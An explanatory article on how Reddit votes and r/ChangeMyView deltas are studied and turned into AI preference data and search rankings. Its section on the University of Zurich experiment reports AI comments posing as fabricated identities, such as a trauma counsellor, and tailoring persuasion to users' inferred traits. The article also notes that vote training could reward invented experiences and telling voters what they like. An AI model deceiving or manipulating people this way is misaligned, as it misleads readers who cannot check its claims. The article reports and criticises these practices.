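Monti and colleagues studied the social intent of comments rather than their vocabulary, using software to detect whether a comment conveyed, for example, knowledge, trust or similarity with the reader. Comments with deltas had 119% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those without, and 80% higher odds of expressing similarity. They were less likely to express praise or admiration. The researchers explain that people who praise the poster are probably supporting the view, not trying to change it.

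Their results on politics are more relevant to voting by agreement. They inferred people's politics from their participation in partisan groups. The odds of a delta were about 71% lower when the poster and the commenter took part in the same partisan group. When both were active in partisan groups, the odds were more than twice as high for opponents as for allies.

On this forum, a delta is more likely to come from a political opponent than from an ally. Allies have less to disagree about, so they have fewer opportunities to change each other's minds, and the pattern doesn't mean that partisans are especially open to the other side. But if people vote by agreement, an upvote is more likely to come from an ally. All the factors in Monti and colleagues' model together explained very little of which comments won deltas, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

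### What else affects a delta

In active discussions, about 70% of posters gave no delta. Tan and colleagues tried to predict who would change their mind from the original post alone. They found that people who did tended to write in a calmer, more organised and more self-confident way, but these signs were weak. Given one poster who changed their mind and one who didn't, the researchers' program would rank the persuadable one higher 54% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a pilot test, human judges did no better than chance.

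Posters might also give in because they are outnumbered. Those who faced more challengers were more likely to award a delta, but this could be because they saw a greater variety of arguments. Tan and colleagues therefore compared single lines of argument with the same number of replies, between two and four. Posters changed their minds more often when a line had one challenger than when it had several. This is some evidence that posters don't simply yield to a crowd, though weaker opening arguments may have attracted more people trying to help.

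The rules ask for a delta even if a view has shifted only slightly. The bus-fare poster gives one for a modified proposal, and someone else might give one after admitting that a single example was wrong. Treating every delta as a reversed opinion therefore exaggerates how much people changed their minds. Counting deltas can also miss changes, because a poster may be persuaded without saying so, or only a week later.

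The challenger's reputation also affects persuasion. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) ran an experiment that randomly hid users' status on the forum. Moderate-status users' persuasion rate rose by 84% relative to the control group, while high-status users' rate fell by 41%. Because the hiding was random, the difference is unlikely to come from high-status users writing better arguments. The effect of status also varied with how wordy the arguments were, and the researchers think people rely on status when they have a lot to process.

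In an earlier, non-experimental study, *Influence via Ethos* (2020), Manzoor, Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a good reputation from the skill that earns one. The published version used seven years of data from more than a million debates. The researchers looked for differences in reputation that came from how much competition users had faced in earlier debates. A user who happened to face many rivals would have fewer past successes than an equally skilled user who faced few. The method works only if that earlier competition affects the new debate through reputation alone. The experiment on hidden status doesn't need that assumption, so it is stronger evidence that names influence deltas.

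Reputation could also help explain why scores and deltas are correlated. Wei and colleagues found that people with more deltas tended to write higher-scoring comments. A well-known challenger might get both upvotes and the poster's attention before anyone has thought hard about the argument.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that 91.3% of users in the discussions it examined had received no deltas and only 2.3% had received more than one. The few who succeed repeatedly may argue differently from everyone else. Personal arguments won more deltas than average, but among users with at least 20 comments, Na and DeDeo found that the most successful tended to argue impersonally and concretely. Advice based on individual winning comments could therefore mislead someone who wants to persuade people regularly.

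Finally, people choose to post on r/ChangeMyView. They have agreed in advance that they might be wrong, and moderators enforce a level of civility that is unusual online. In Efstratiou's study, partisans who took part there scored slightly lower in their home communities, so they may not be typical of those communities either. An argument that persuades someone who asked for opposing views could fail with someone who didn't ask for them.

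### Forecasts and stories

Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to predict what will win a delta. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) gave Llama 3.1 language models part of a discussion and asked them to estimate the chance that the poster would eventually award a delta. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

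After the researchers adjusted the models' estimates using a small amount of data, the larger model scored 0.238 and the smaller one 0.236, both slightly worse than a simple reference forecast. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer models might do better, but the result is consistent with the difficulty Tan and colleagues had in identifying open-minded posters.

Information about how people argued improved the predictions. Concessions had the strongest positive association with deltas, followed by empathy. Challenging the other person's assumptions had a negative association, and logical reasoning and evidence had a weaker negative one. Freeborn and colleagues relied mainly on language models to label these strategies, and acknowledge that the "logic" label may include comments that mention evidence without using it well.

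The result for concessions seems to contradict Musi and colleagues, who found concessions about equally often in winning and losing comments, but the two studies counted different things. Musi and colleagues looked for a specific construction, marked by words such as "but" and "however", in pairs of comments on similar topics. Freeborn and colleagues' category also included offering compromises and finding common ground. Concessions may also be more common in discussions that are already going well, so they could predict a delta without helping to cause it.

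In the second study, *ARGUS* (2026), Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues examined whether stories persuade. They trained software on 620 posts and comments that people had rated for narrative features, then applied it to 963,253 comments. After they adjusted for comment length and differences between users, comments that were one standard deviation more story-like had about 57% higher odds of earning a delta. Arousing curiosity about missing details had the strongest association, with 82% higher odds. Stronger surprise was associated with 11% lower odds, although comments that the software classed as containing surprise did better than those without it.

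Earlier studies had found little or no advantage for stories. Nabhani and colleagues found a clear one, and they attribute the difference to measuring how story-like a comment is instead of sorting comments into stories and non-stories. That may be part of the reason, but they also found a clear advantage when they sorted comments that way. They also compared comments with deltas to nearly everything else in the discussions, including remarks that may never have been meant to persuade anyone. Comparing stories with other serious attempts to persuade the same poster would be a fairer test.

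Both studies and the work of Musi and colleagues drew on discussions from 2013 to 2015 that Tan and colleagues collected, so any agreement among their findings rests partly on the same conversations.

### The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI comments

*I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, used that collection because its comments were written before 2016 and so could not have come from such models. Researchers can't assume this about recent discussions on r/ChangeMyView.

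In April 2025, the forum's moderators disclosed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there over several months. The accounts posed as ordinary users, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and neither the moderators nor the posters had agreed to take part.

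In a draft of the results, the researchers claimed that the AI comments had won deltas at three to six times the human rate. They defended the secrecy as necessary for a realistic test. The moderators complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. After a public outcry and a legal threat from Reddit, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish. The claim was therefore never formally reviewed or published.

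Even if the count of deltas was right, the comparison with humans is hard to interpret. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. Suppose 40 of every 100 human replies are quick remarks that never win deltas, and the other 60 win three deltas in total. The human rate is then 3% overall but 5% for serious replies. If an AI system always writes a serious reply and wins a delta 10% of the time, it does more than three times as well as the average human reply, but only twice as well as a serious one. It might also reply sooner, which would help it win deltas whatever it said.

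The deltas also wouldn't show whether the AI comments were accurate, or whether the posters still held their new views a month later. In this experiment, a poster who gave a delta to a trauma counsellor's account of her work would have been persuaded partly by experiences the AI had made up. Arguments from personal experience are among those that win the most deltas, and a model can invent such experience whenever it would be useful. Training an assistant on deltas instead of upvotes would reduce the reward for repeating what bystanders already believe, but it could reward convincing lies.

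## How comment scores become training labels and search rankings

Deltas are rare and come mostly from one forum, but every Reddit comment has a score, so developers who want preference data can collect millions of scores. They have to choose which comments to compare and how large a difference in score counts as a preference, and those choices affect how much dissent ends up in the data. Scores can also affect an AI search tool's answers without any training, if the tool builds those answers from the highest-scoring comments.

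### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. Each pair consists of a post asking for something, such as cooking advice, and two direct replies. Stanford's data card, last updated in March 2023, explains how the dataset was built.

They chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where they expected readers to value helpful answers with some objective basis. The engineering, cooking and baking subreddits supplied the most pairs, followed by r/ChangeMyView with 41,646, about 11% of the total. Direct replies in r/ChangeMyView mostly argue against the poster, so its labels usually show which objection readers preferred.

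For each subreddit, the creators took the 1,000 highest-scoring posts and used Reddit's search to find similar ones, up to 7,500 in all. They kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. They collected up to 50 comments per post, excluding those by moderators, deleted users and the original poster.

They then compared the comments under each post in pairs. If the later comment had the higher score, they labelled it as preferred. They discarded pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because it might have done so only by having more time to collect votes. The card's list of rules reverses this order, but that appears to be a mistake, since the preferred comment is the later one in both the card's explanation and its description of the data.

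In the invented thread about bus fares, SHP's rule would discard the pair containing the quick reply (+70) and the later reply about night buses (+6). If another reply arrived after ten hours and reached +12, the rule would label it as preferred to the one about night buses.

The rule corrects for only one unfair advantage. A later comment can still win because readers share its opinion or know its author, or because two early downvotes pushed the earlier one down the page. The creators also warn that herding may make the labels differ from what people would choose if they voted independently.

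### Whether downvoted comments can enter SHP

Both comments in an SHP pair need a score of at least 2. A comment starts at 1, so its upvotes have to outnumber its downvotes. A comment with many downvotes can still qualify, for example with 200 upvotes and 199 downvotes.

The creators wanted labels that show which of two replies is more helpful, so leaving out comments that readers had rejected made sense. Many such comments are rude or useless, but the threshold also removes good comments that readers rejected for their conclusions. It is also stricter than it looks. In Wei and colleagues' data from r/ChangeMyView, about 57% of comments scored 1 or less, although their data included replies to other comments and SHP uses only direct replies to the post.

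If everyone in a community upvoted comments they agreed with and downvoted those they disagreed with, a comment supporting the minority's side would always get more downvotes than upvotes, and SHP would contain no dissent from that community. Dissenting comments get into the dataset when some voters reward quality, or when people who disagree don't downvote.

In the earlier example, where half of 100 voters vote by agreement and half by quality, the good comment for the prevailing view (+70) and the good dissenting one (+30) would both qualify for SHP. The threshold has the advantage of excluding the bad comment for the prevailing view (−30). But if the +70 comment was posted after the dissenting one, SHP would label the dissenting one as worse, even though the two are equally good.

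Stanford's card includes several other warnings. The preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. A model trained on one subreddit's preferences will poorly predict an unrelated subreddit's preferences.

The creators also advise people who train on SHP to consider using only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, and to limit how many pairs come from one post. A post with 50 comments could in theory produce 1,225 pairs. SHP applies neither limit, so whether a model learns from pairs with close scores depends on whether its developer filters them out.

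### ComPRed and the ratio of two

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built both limits into a dataset called ComPRed. It has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits: 71 on science, 63 on politics, 37 on gender and sexuality, 11 on finance and five on history. The political subreddits supplied 242,485 pairs, while those on gender and sexuality supplied more than half the total.

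SHP draws on communities chosen because they value helpful answers. Kumar and colleagues instead looked for communities that discuss similar topics but have different values, such as r/Conservative and a subreddit for questions to liberals. Each pair comes with the name of its subreddit, so a developer can use community conditioning, which means telling the model whose votes it is learning from.

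The researchers started with an archive of Reddit threads collected in April 2023 and kept posts that a classifier labelled as questions. As in SHP, the preferred comment had to be posted later than the other and have a higher score. Its score also had to be at least twice as high. They randomly chose up to five qualifying pairs per thread.

They also removed comments that contained links. This makes the text easier for a model to imitate, but it excludes comments that linked to evidence, and linking to evidence was associated with winning deltas on r/ChangeMyView.

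Applied literally, the ratio rule excludes comments with negative scores. Scores of 10 and −5 give a ratio of −2, and scores of −5 and −20 give 0.25, both below the minimum. The rule is also a poor test of how much evidence there is for a preference. It accepts scores of 4 and 2, which differ by two votes, but rejects scores of 1,000 and 600, which differ by 400.

Kumar and colleagues write that the subreddit matters because the same two comments would get vastly different votes in a liberal and a conservative forum. This is plausible, but ComPRed doesn't match identical comments across forums the way the study of copied Amazon reviews matched identical reviews. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats each community as if its members shared the same preferences.

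### How a 70% majority becomes a unanimous label

Suppose two well-written replies take opposite sides, and each of 1,000 voters upvotes only the reply they agree with. In a community split 55 to 45, the scores are 550 and 450, ignoring the point each comment starts with. The ratio is 1.22, so ComPRed's filter drops the pair. In a community split 70 to 30, the scores are 700 and 300. The ratio is 2.33, so the filter keeps the pair, with one reply marked "preferred". The label given to the model doesn't include the 300 votes for the other reply.

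If p is the majority's share of the voters, the filter keeps a pair only if

p / (1 − p) ≥ 2,

which means that p has to be at least two-thirds. The questions that divide a community most evenly therefore drop out, and the model learns from those where one side dominates.

Downvotes can raise the ratio between the two scores. Suppose 60% of the people who disagree with a reply also downvote it. In the community split 55 to 45, the majority's reply loses 270 points and ends at 280, while the minority's loses 330 and ends at 120. The ratio is again 2.33, so the filter now keeps the pair.

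| Voters' opinions | Opponents who also downvote | Majority's reply | Minority's reply | Ratio | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 55% to 45% | None | 550 | 450 | 1.22 | Dropped |
| 70% to 30% | None | 700 | 300 | 2.33 | Kept |
| 55% to 45% | 60% | 280 | 120 | 2.33 | Kept |
| 70% to 30% | All | 400 | −400 | −1 | Dropped |

A developer who sees a ratio of 2.33 can't tell a large majority from a smaller one whose members downvote more. When everyone downvotes, the minority's reply drops out of the data, so the model isn't trained on it, even as the losing reply.

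Repetition makes this loss of information worse. Suppose the community split 70 to 30 has the same argument in 100 threads. If each voter's choice were a separate training example, 70% of the examples would favour the majority's answer, but with one label per thread, all 100 labels favour it. In the formula for reward models, a 70% preference corresponds to the majority's answer scoring about 0.85 points higher than the other. When every label favours the same answer, training keeps increasing that lead, and a lead of 4 points corresponds to a 98% preference.

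Without a ratio filter, the same would happen in the community split 55 to 45, because the larger side would still win nearly every thread. ComPRed drops those pairs, which avoids presenting a narrow majority as unanimous but doesn't teach the model that opinion is divided.

### Training on the margin

A developer can instead tell the model how close the vote was. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, proposed vote-based preference optimization, which replaces the label "preferred" with an estimated probability that a person would prefer the first reply:

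P(first reply preferred) = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two replies' votes, and c is a positive number that pulls the estimate towards 50% when there are few votes. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. The researchers start with a Beta(c, c) distribution for the true preference, which is centred on 50%. They treat each vote as one person choosing between the replies, update the distribution to Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c), and use its average as the estimate.

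With c set to 1, the formula gives 67% for one vote to none and 99% for 100 votes to none. In one SHP thread, someone asked whether other people also reduce the sugar in recipes. A reply defending the sugar scored 101, and three replies from people who cut it scored 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary labels treat 101 against 9 and 15 against 14 as equally clear preferences, while the formula gives 91% for the first pair and 52% for the second.

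In the example with 700 and 300 votes, it gives 701/1,002, or 70%. If d is the lead that the model gives the majority's reply, the training loss is

−0.7 × log σ(d) − 0.3 × log σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The loss is lowest when d is about 0.85, so training tends to move d toward that value. With an ordinary label, the weights are 1 and 0, and increasing d always lowers the loss.

A model trained to keep this margin won't necessarily give the minority's answer 30% of the time. In direct preference optimization (DPO), d is the change in the log of the odds between the two replies, multiplied by a small number, β, which Cho and colleagues set to 0.1. To reach a lead of 0.85, the model has to multiply the odds of the majority's reply relative to the minority's by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. This is far from a 70 to 30 split, although in replies of several hundred words it requires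 only small changes in the probability of each word, because those changes multiply.

The method also inherits the faults of the scores. Cho and colleagues treated SHP's scores as counts of votes for each reply. For the community split 55 to 45 in which many people downvote, the scores of 280 and 120 would give an estimate of 70%. The formula also can't restore comments that SHP excluded.

In tests on SHP, the researchers compared several training methods by asking GPT-4 Turbo whether a model's replies were better than those it wrote before preference training. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a set of general instructions, ordinary DPO won 32.7% of these comparisons and the vote-based version won 55.4%. A simpler method, which treats every label as having a 30% chance of being wrong regardless of the votes, reached 52.1%. Most of the gain may therefore come from making the labels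 less certain rather than from knowing which votes were close. With Pythia, a smaller model, the vote-based version beat DPO by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. None of these tests measured whether minority opinions survived.

Votes can also reward something other than agreement. One SHP post asked why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. A one-line reply telling the poster to search for "human homunculus" scored 21, and a longer one about how hair absorbs heat scored 9. Cho and colleagues think the short reply did well because it was engaging, even though it was less clear. Its score was 2.33 times the other's, so a filter requiring a ratio of 2 would keep the pair.

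### Who has trained models on votes

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes how Anthropic researchers first trained preference models on public data, including Reddit votes, before fine-tuning them on other preference data. From each Reddit post, they took two sequences of comments that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They combined these pairs with others from Wikipedia and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. StackExchange supplied about 70% of the mixture, so Reddit's influence on these models was limited.

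Meta used SHP in 2023 as one of several public datasets for the reward models behind Llama 2, along with a much larger set of comparisons it had collected itself.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, used SHP to test ways of training PaLM 2 models with fewer computing resources. The best reward model gave the preferred comment the higher score in 83.2% of test pairs, compared with about 73% for a smaller model trained by SHP's creators. The Google researchers then trained PaLM 2 against a reward model. In 63% of comparisons, a larger PaLM 2 model judged the resulting replies more helpful than a baseline's. This was a research experiment, so it doesn't show that Google used Reddit votes in a product. The 83.2% measures how well the model predicted votes, and a model could do well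 by learning what a subreddit's voters like to hear.

Vote datasets have kept growing. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* has between one and ten million rows from Reddit and StackExchange. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large-scale preference modelling, used posts and replies from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. The researchers randomly sampled two replies to the same post and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. They also considered controlling the vote margin between the two replies. Researchers were therefore still turning votes into preference labels in 2025, but the fact that they collected Reddit data doesn't establish how much it influenced the finished models.

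It is unclear how common the practice is in 2026, because companies seldom publish the preference data behind their leading assistants, and a reward model can be trained on votes, directly or indirectly, without its users knowing.

### Votes and Reddit's AI search

Votes may also influence an AI system that never trained on them. Reddit's AI search uses retrieval, which means it finds posts related to a question, selects comments from them, and writes an answer that quotes and links to those comments. Search Engine Journal reports that Reddit launched the feature as Reddit Answers in December 2024 and had merged it into the site's main search by May 2026.

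Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined which comments Reddit's AI search selects in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, a University of Illinois preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They used a language model to turn recent posts from 20 advice and support subreddits, such as r/personalfinance, r/AskDocs and r/relationship_advice, into 10,000 short questions. They ran each question through the search three times, then collected the 30,000 answers and the full discussions behind them, which contained 14.68 million comments.

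The researchers compared comments the system selected with others in the same thread, so differences between topics or communities can't explain the results. For each increase of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank within its thread, the odds of selection were 2.88 times as high. An increase of that size would raise a 5% chance of selection to about 13%. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the typical unselected comment.

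Only 0.53% of selected comments had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all the comments the researchers collected. Comments with Reddit's "controversial" flag, which marks a mixture of upvotes and downvotes, were also less likely to be selected. Their odds of selection were about 26% lower after the researchers allowed for score and other features, though this estimate was much less precise.

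Early comments also did better. Selected comments typically appeared 1.2 hours after the post, and the rest 5.9 hours after it. The SHP dataset excludes pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, since its head start may explain the score, but Reddit's AI search appears to preserve that advantage in the comments it shows readers.

These results don't show that the system uses scores. Voters and the system may both favour comments that answer the question, and Goyal and colleagues say their observational study can't establish causes. They repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post, and the association with score held. A causal test would require changing a comment's score while keeping everything else the same.

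The results also do not show how the system treats dissent, because the researchers did not label what each comment argued. A downvoted reply in r/AskDocs may contain dangerous medical advice, and leaving it out could protect readers. The study included no political forums, where a low score might more often reflect disagreement.

The system's choices can differ from voters' tastes. Voters slightly favoured toxic comments, but among comments of similar visibility, the system was less likely to select toxic ones. The system was also more likely to select more formal comments and less likely to select those about personal experience. Both differences shrank but remained after the researchers adjusted for score, position and timing.

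Score also mattered when the system searched for posts. The researchers knew which post each question came from, so they could check whether the system found it. In the larger communities, the odds of finding it were 24% higher for each 2.7-fold increase in the post's score. The system could therefore miss a high-scoring comment because the post it appeared under had a low score.

Each answer typically drew on posts from about seven communities. Fewer than a fifth of the posts came from the community where the question was asked, and for questions from smaller communities, about two-thirds came from larger ones. Mixing communities could restore some lost disagreement, since an opinion that voters reject in one subreddit may be the prevailing view in another, but it could also replace a small community's view with a larger one's.

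The written answer then hides some of the remaining differences. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. "I leased a car and regretted it" might become "leasing can be a mistake", which doesn't tell the reader that the advice rests on one person's experience. The answers link to the original comments, so a reader can look up the disagreement, but nobody can do that with a preference label inside a trained model.

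Reddit's votes had little chance to shape answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, two general-purpose models. Only 18 of their 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit. The researchers used these older models through OpenAI's API, and the ChatGPT app may search differently.

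## What models trained on community votes learn about their audience

Researchers infer what a model learned from votes by observing its behaviour, and the answer depends on the task they give it. A model may correctly predict that r/Conservative will upvote a comment against gun control, or write such a comment when asked for that community's view. It may also argue against gun control with anyone who mentions guns, without being asked for a conservative answer. The model has adopted the community's opinion only in the last case, but most experiments have tested prediction or writing on request.

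### Adding the subreddit's name

Kumar and colleagues used their ComPRed dataset to test community conditioning. They put the subreddit's name in front of each question, both while training Llama 2 7B to imitate preferred comments and during the DPO stage that followed. Their results are an early indication of what training on votes can do, since they date from October 2024 and come from a small model released in 2023.

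As a preliminary check, they trained reward models with and without the names and counted how often each model picked the higher-scoring comment. For the main test, the assistant models wrote replies to new questions, and GPT-4 predicted which reply would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

| Subject | Reward model's accuracy without names | Accuracy with names | Conditioned model's wins over the unconditioned one | Wins with a random name over the correct name |
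|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |

Subreddit names barely helped the reward models. In politics, they raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or about 51 more correct choices among 6,431 pairs. The names made more difference to the written replies. The model trained with names won 59.7% of political comparisons with a model trained on the same votes without them. When the researchers gave it the name of a random political subreddit, its replies won only 41.2% of comparisons with those it wrote under the correct name.

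A wrong subreddit name can do harm unrelated to ideology. ComPRed's political subreddits include r/ukpolitics, r/syriancivilwar and r/monarchism, so a question about the US Senate might have received an answer suited to British politics.

The 59.7% also looks high compared with GPT-4's other verdicts. Against a model trained only to imitate preferred comments, the unconditioned model won 58.2% of political comparisons and the conditioned one won 59.9%. If GPT-4 had judged every reply on a single scale, as the standard formula for reward models assumes, those two figures would imply that the conditioned model beats the unconditioned one only about 52% of the time. GPT-4 may have applied different standards in different comparisons, perhaps giving weight to a reply's politics mainly when the two replies were of similar quality.

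### Why the name adds so little

Voters in different subreddits may mostly reward the same things. A clear answer or a good joke could do well in both r/Conservative and r/socialism, and a reward model can recognise either one even if its input doesn't include the subreddit.

The subreddit's name may also be redundant when the post itself suggests who will be voting, as when it begins "Fellow conservatives". Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to identify the subreddit from the post alone. They then checked whether the conditioned model won less often when the classifier was more confident in the correct subreddit.

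The name was only slightly less useful when the classifier could identify the subreddit. The regression coefficient on the log of the classifier's confidence was −0.0234 (p = 0.004). If that confidence rose from 1% to nearly 100%, the odds of a win would fall by about 10%, lowering a 60% win rate to about 57%.

This test may understate how much a post reveals about its audience. The classifier was bad at recognising posts from r/Conservative, with an F1 score of 31 out of 100, compared with 96 for r/YangForPresidentHQ. (F1 combines the share of a subreddit's posts that the classifier found with how often it was right when it named that subreddit.) But ComPRed also includes r/AskConservatives and r/AskAConservative. Mistaking one of these three subreddits for another counts as an error in this test, even though a model that writes replies may only need to detect that the audience is conservative.

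The way ComPRed pairs comments could also explain the reward models' small gain. Both comments in a pair come from the same subreddit, and both normally have positive scores. In a one-sided forum, they will often support the same side. If r/Conservative users prefer conservative replies, that doesn't help a model choose between two conservative replies. The gain could therefore be small even if a dissenting reply would have scored much lower.

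### Judges who guess at upvotes

Human judges also preferred the conditioned model, by a wide margin for r/Conservative. For each of 29 posts from that subreddit, three self-identified conservative Reddit users predicted which of two replies would get more upvotes. They chose the conditioned model's reply in 50.6% of the 87 judgements and the other reply in 27.6%, and called the rest ties. Across eight subreddits, the conditioned model led by 46.5% to 37.1%.

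These judges were guessing how other people would vote, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for r/Conservative. That score may overstate their agreement, because when more than three people had judged a batch, the researchers kept the three who agreed most.

Many of the judges also had little experience of the subreddits. Across the study, 58% at least occasionally used the subreddit they judged, and the researchers asked newcomers to browse it for five to ten minutes and look at the upvote counts. Someone who barely knows r/Conservative might pick whichever reply sounds more like a stereotypical conservative, and GPT-4 might do the same. Human judges and GPT-4 agreed 69.8% of the time, but some of that agreement could come from making the same mistake.

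Some of the preference may have come from better writing. The share of replies that at least one judge marked as gibberish or repetitive was 14.2% for the conditioned model and 18.8% for the unconditioned model. Accuracy counted for little, because judges had instructions to treat factual errors as minor.

In one published example, a user of r/Conservative asked for a news source that was right about 90% of the time. The unconditioned model recommended CNN, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC, among others. The conditioned model suggested Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all three judges expected its reply to get more upvotes. They were probably right about the votes, but nobody checked which outlets were more accurate, which is what the user had asked.

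Kumar and colleagues warn that models like theirs could reinforce echo chambers by favouring a community's norms over dissenting views, and could alienate members who differ from the majority. They also see a benefit, because the conditioned model did particularly well in r/Conservative and r/AskWomen, while earlier research had found that language models tend to lean liberal and to reflect men's voices more than women's. A conservative who keeps getting liberal answers might reasonably welcome a model better suited to her community.

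An assistant could provide that benefit without hiding the other side, by explaining how r/Conservative users see a question and adding that others disagree. Training a model to win upvotes there does little to reward it for mentioning the disagreement.

### Models that voice a group's opinions

Models can learn to reproduce a group's opinions without any votes, by imitating what its members write. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on tweets by committed Democrats and Republicans. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) reports 4.7 million tweets for each party.

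The researchers then prompted each model for opinions on 16 public figures and 14 social groups, and compared the results with a 2020 survey of 3,080 American adults. The models' answers matched those of each party's supporters much better than several simpler methods did. Jiang and colleagues meant this to help the two sides understand each other, which is a good use for a model that voices opinions on request.

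According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), *OpinionGPT* (2023) trained a small add-on to a language model for each of eleven groups, including liberals and conservatives, using subreddits where people ask members of that group questions. Users choose which group should answer. The aim was to make biases explicit instead of trying to remove them.

In both projects, users know whose views the model reproduces. The same training could mislead users who didn't know, for example if a company trained its assistant on a conservative forum and presented the assistant as neutral.

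These results also make it harder to isolate the effect of votes. If a model trained on r/Conservative sounds conservative, it may have learned this from the comments rather than their scores. Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that preference training matters. When their model had only imitated preferred comments, adding the subreddit's name made no difference in politics (the version with the name won 50.4% of comparisons). The advantage appeared only after DPO. But they didn't measure which opinions the replies expressed.

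### Predicting votes from what is typical

Researchers can predict votes to some extent without showing a model any scores. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, started from the idea that the replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another. Their method converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and calculates how densely the replies to them cluster around each candidate reply. If x is the candidate's embedding and x₁ to x₁₅₀ are those of the earlier replies, its density is

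D(x) = (1/150) × Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two embeddings and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. A reply close to many earlier ones gets a high value, and the method predicts that voters will prefer it.

On SHP's pairs from r/ChangeMyView, this method picked the preferred reply 61% of the time, compared with 68% for a reward model trained on the votes and 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 57% when it used 1,000 random replies instead of replies to similar posts. Across seven subreddits, its accuracy ranged from 57% in r/AskCulinary to 72% in r/AskHistorians, where the reward model reached 74%.

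Typicality alone was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the reward model's advantage over guessing in r/ChangeMyView. Voters there may prefer familiar objections, which would fit voting by agreement, but a typical reply is also more likely to be on topic and written in a suitable style. Because of SHP's minimum score, the method also measured resemblance to comments that had already attracted some approval.

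This could make the method a poor guide to persuasion. An unusual argument might change the poster's mind and still get a low density. Gerard and Volkova compared density with votes but not with deltas.

They also used density to train models, treating the denser of two replies as preferred and applying DPO. They tried this for eating-disorder support communities and for Russian-language groups documenting a conflict, where asking people to label replies would be difficult or ethically risky. AI judges compared the results for relevance and authenticity. Density-trained models won about 54% to 58% of comparisons with models that had only imitated the community's text, according to the paper's table. (Its text gives 58.8% for the Reddit community, where the table has 53.8%.)

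An authentic reply can still be harmful, especially in a community of people with eating disorders. Gerard and Volkova warn that their method reproduces a community's harmful norms and misinformation, and advise against using it for general-purpose systems. They also ask who speaks for a community, since people who keep quiet or have left don't affect what counts as typical.

The method can go wrong even without such biases. In one conversation about the safety of a weight-loss drug from compounding pharmacies, neither candidate reply was suitable, but the method still ranked a sentence defining the keto diet above the other reply.

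### How well models recognise what a community values

Training on votes would add little if an assistant could already tell what each community likes. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could, using 75,000 comments posted to 15 subreddits between May 2016 and February 2017. They labelled comments in the top 5% of their subreddit's scores as high and those in the bottom 70% as low, and left out the rest.

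The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random high comment above a random low one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o scored highest among the models given only instructions, at 0.62 when it had the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit. GPT-5-mini never exceeded 0.57, and asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Two models with about four billion parameters each, trained on the labels, reached 0.70 and 0.71 with the same context. ModernBERT, a model designed for classifying text, had the best result, 0.74.

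When given simple instructions, the general-purpose models rejected more than 80% of the high comments. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often marked down short, funny or profane comments that the community had enjoyed. Stronger models are now available and may do better. But the results suggest that training on votes taught the smaller models something that a larger model's general standard for a good comment didn't cover.

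The task is hard partly because the comments labeled "low", the bottom 70%, include ones that hardly anyone saw as well as ones that voters rejected. A model that calls an excellent but ignored comment "high" is counted as wrong. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that timing and visibility affect their labels, so some of a model's errors may reflect luck rather than a failure to understand the community.

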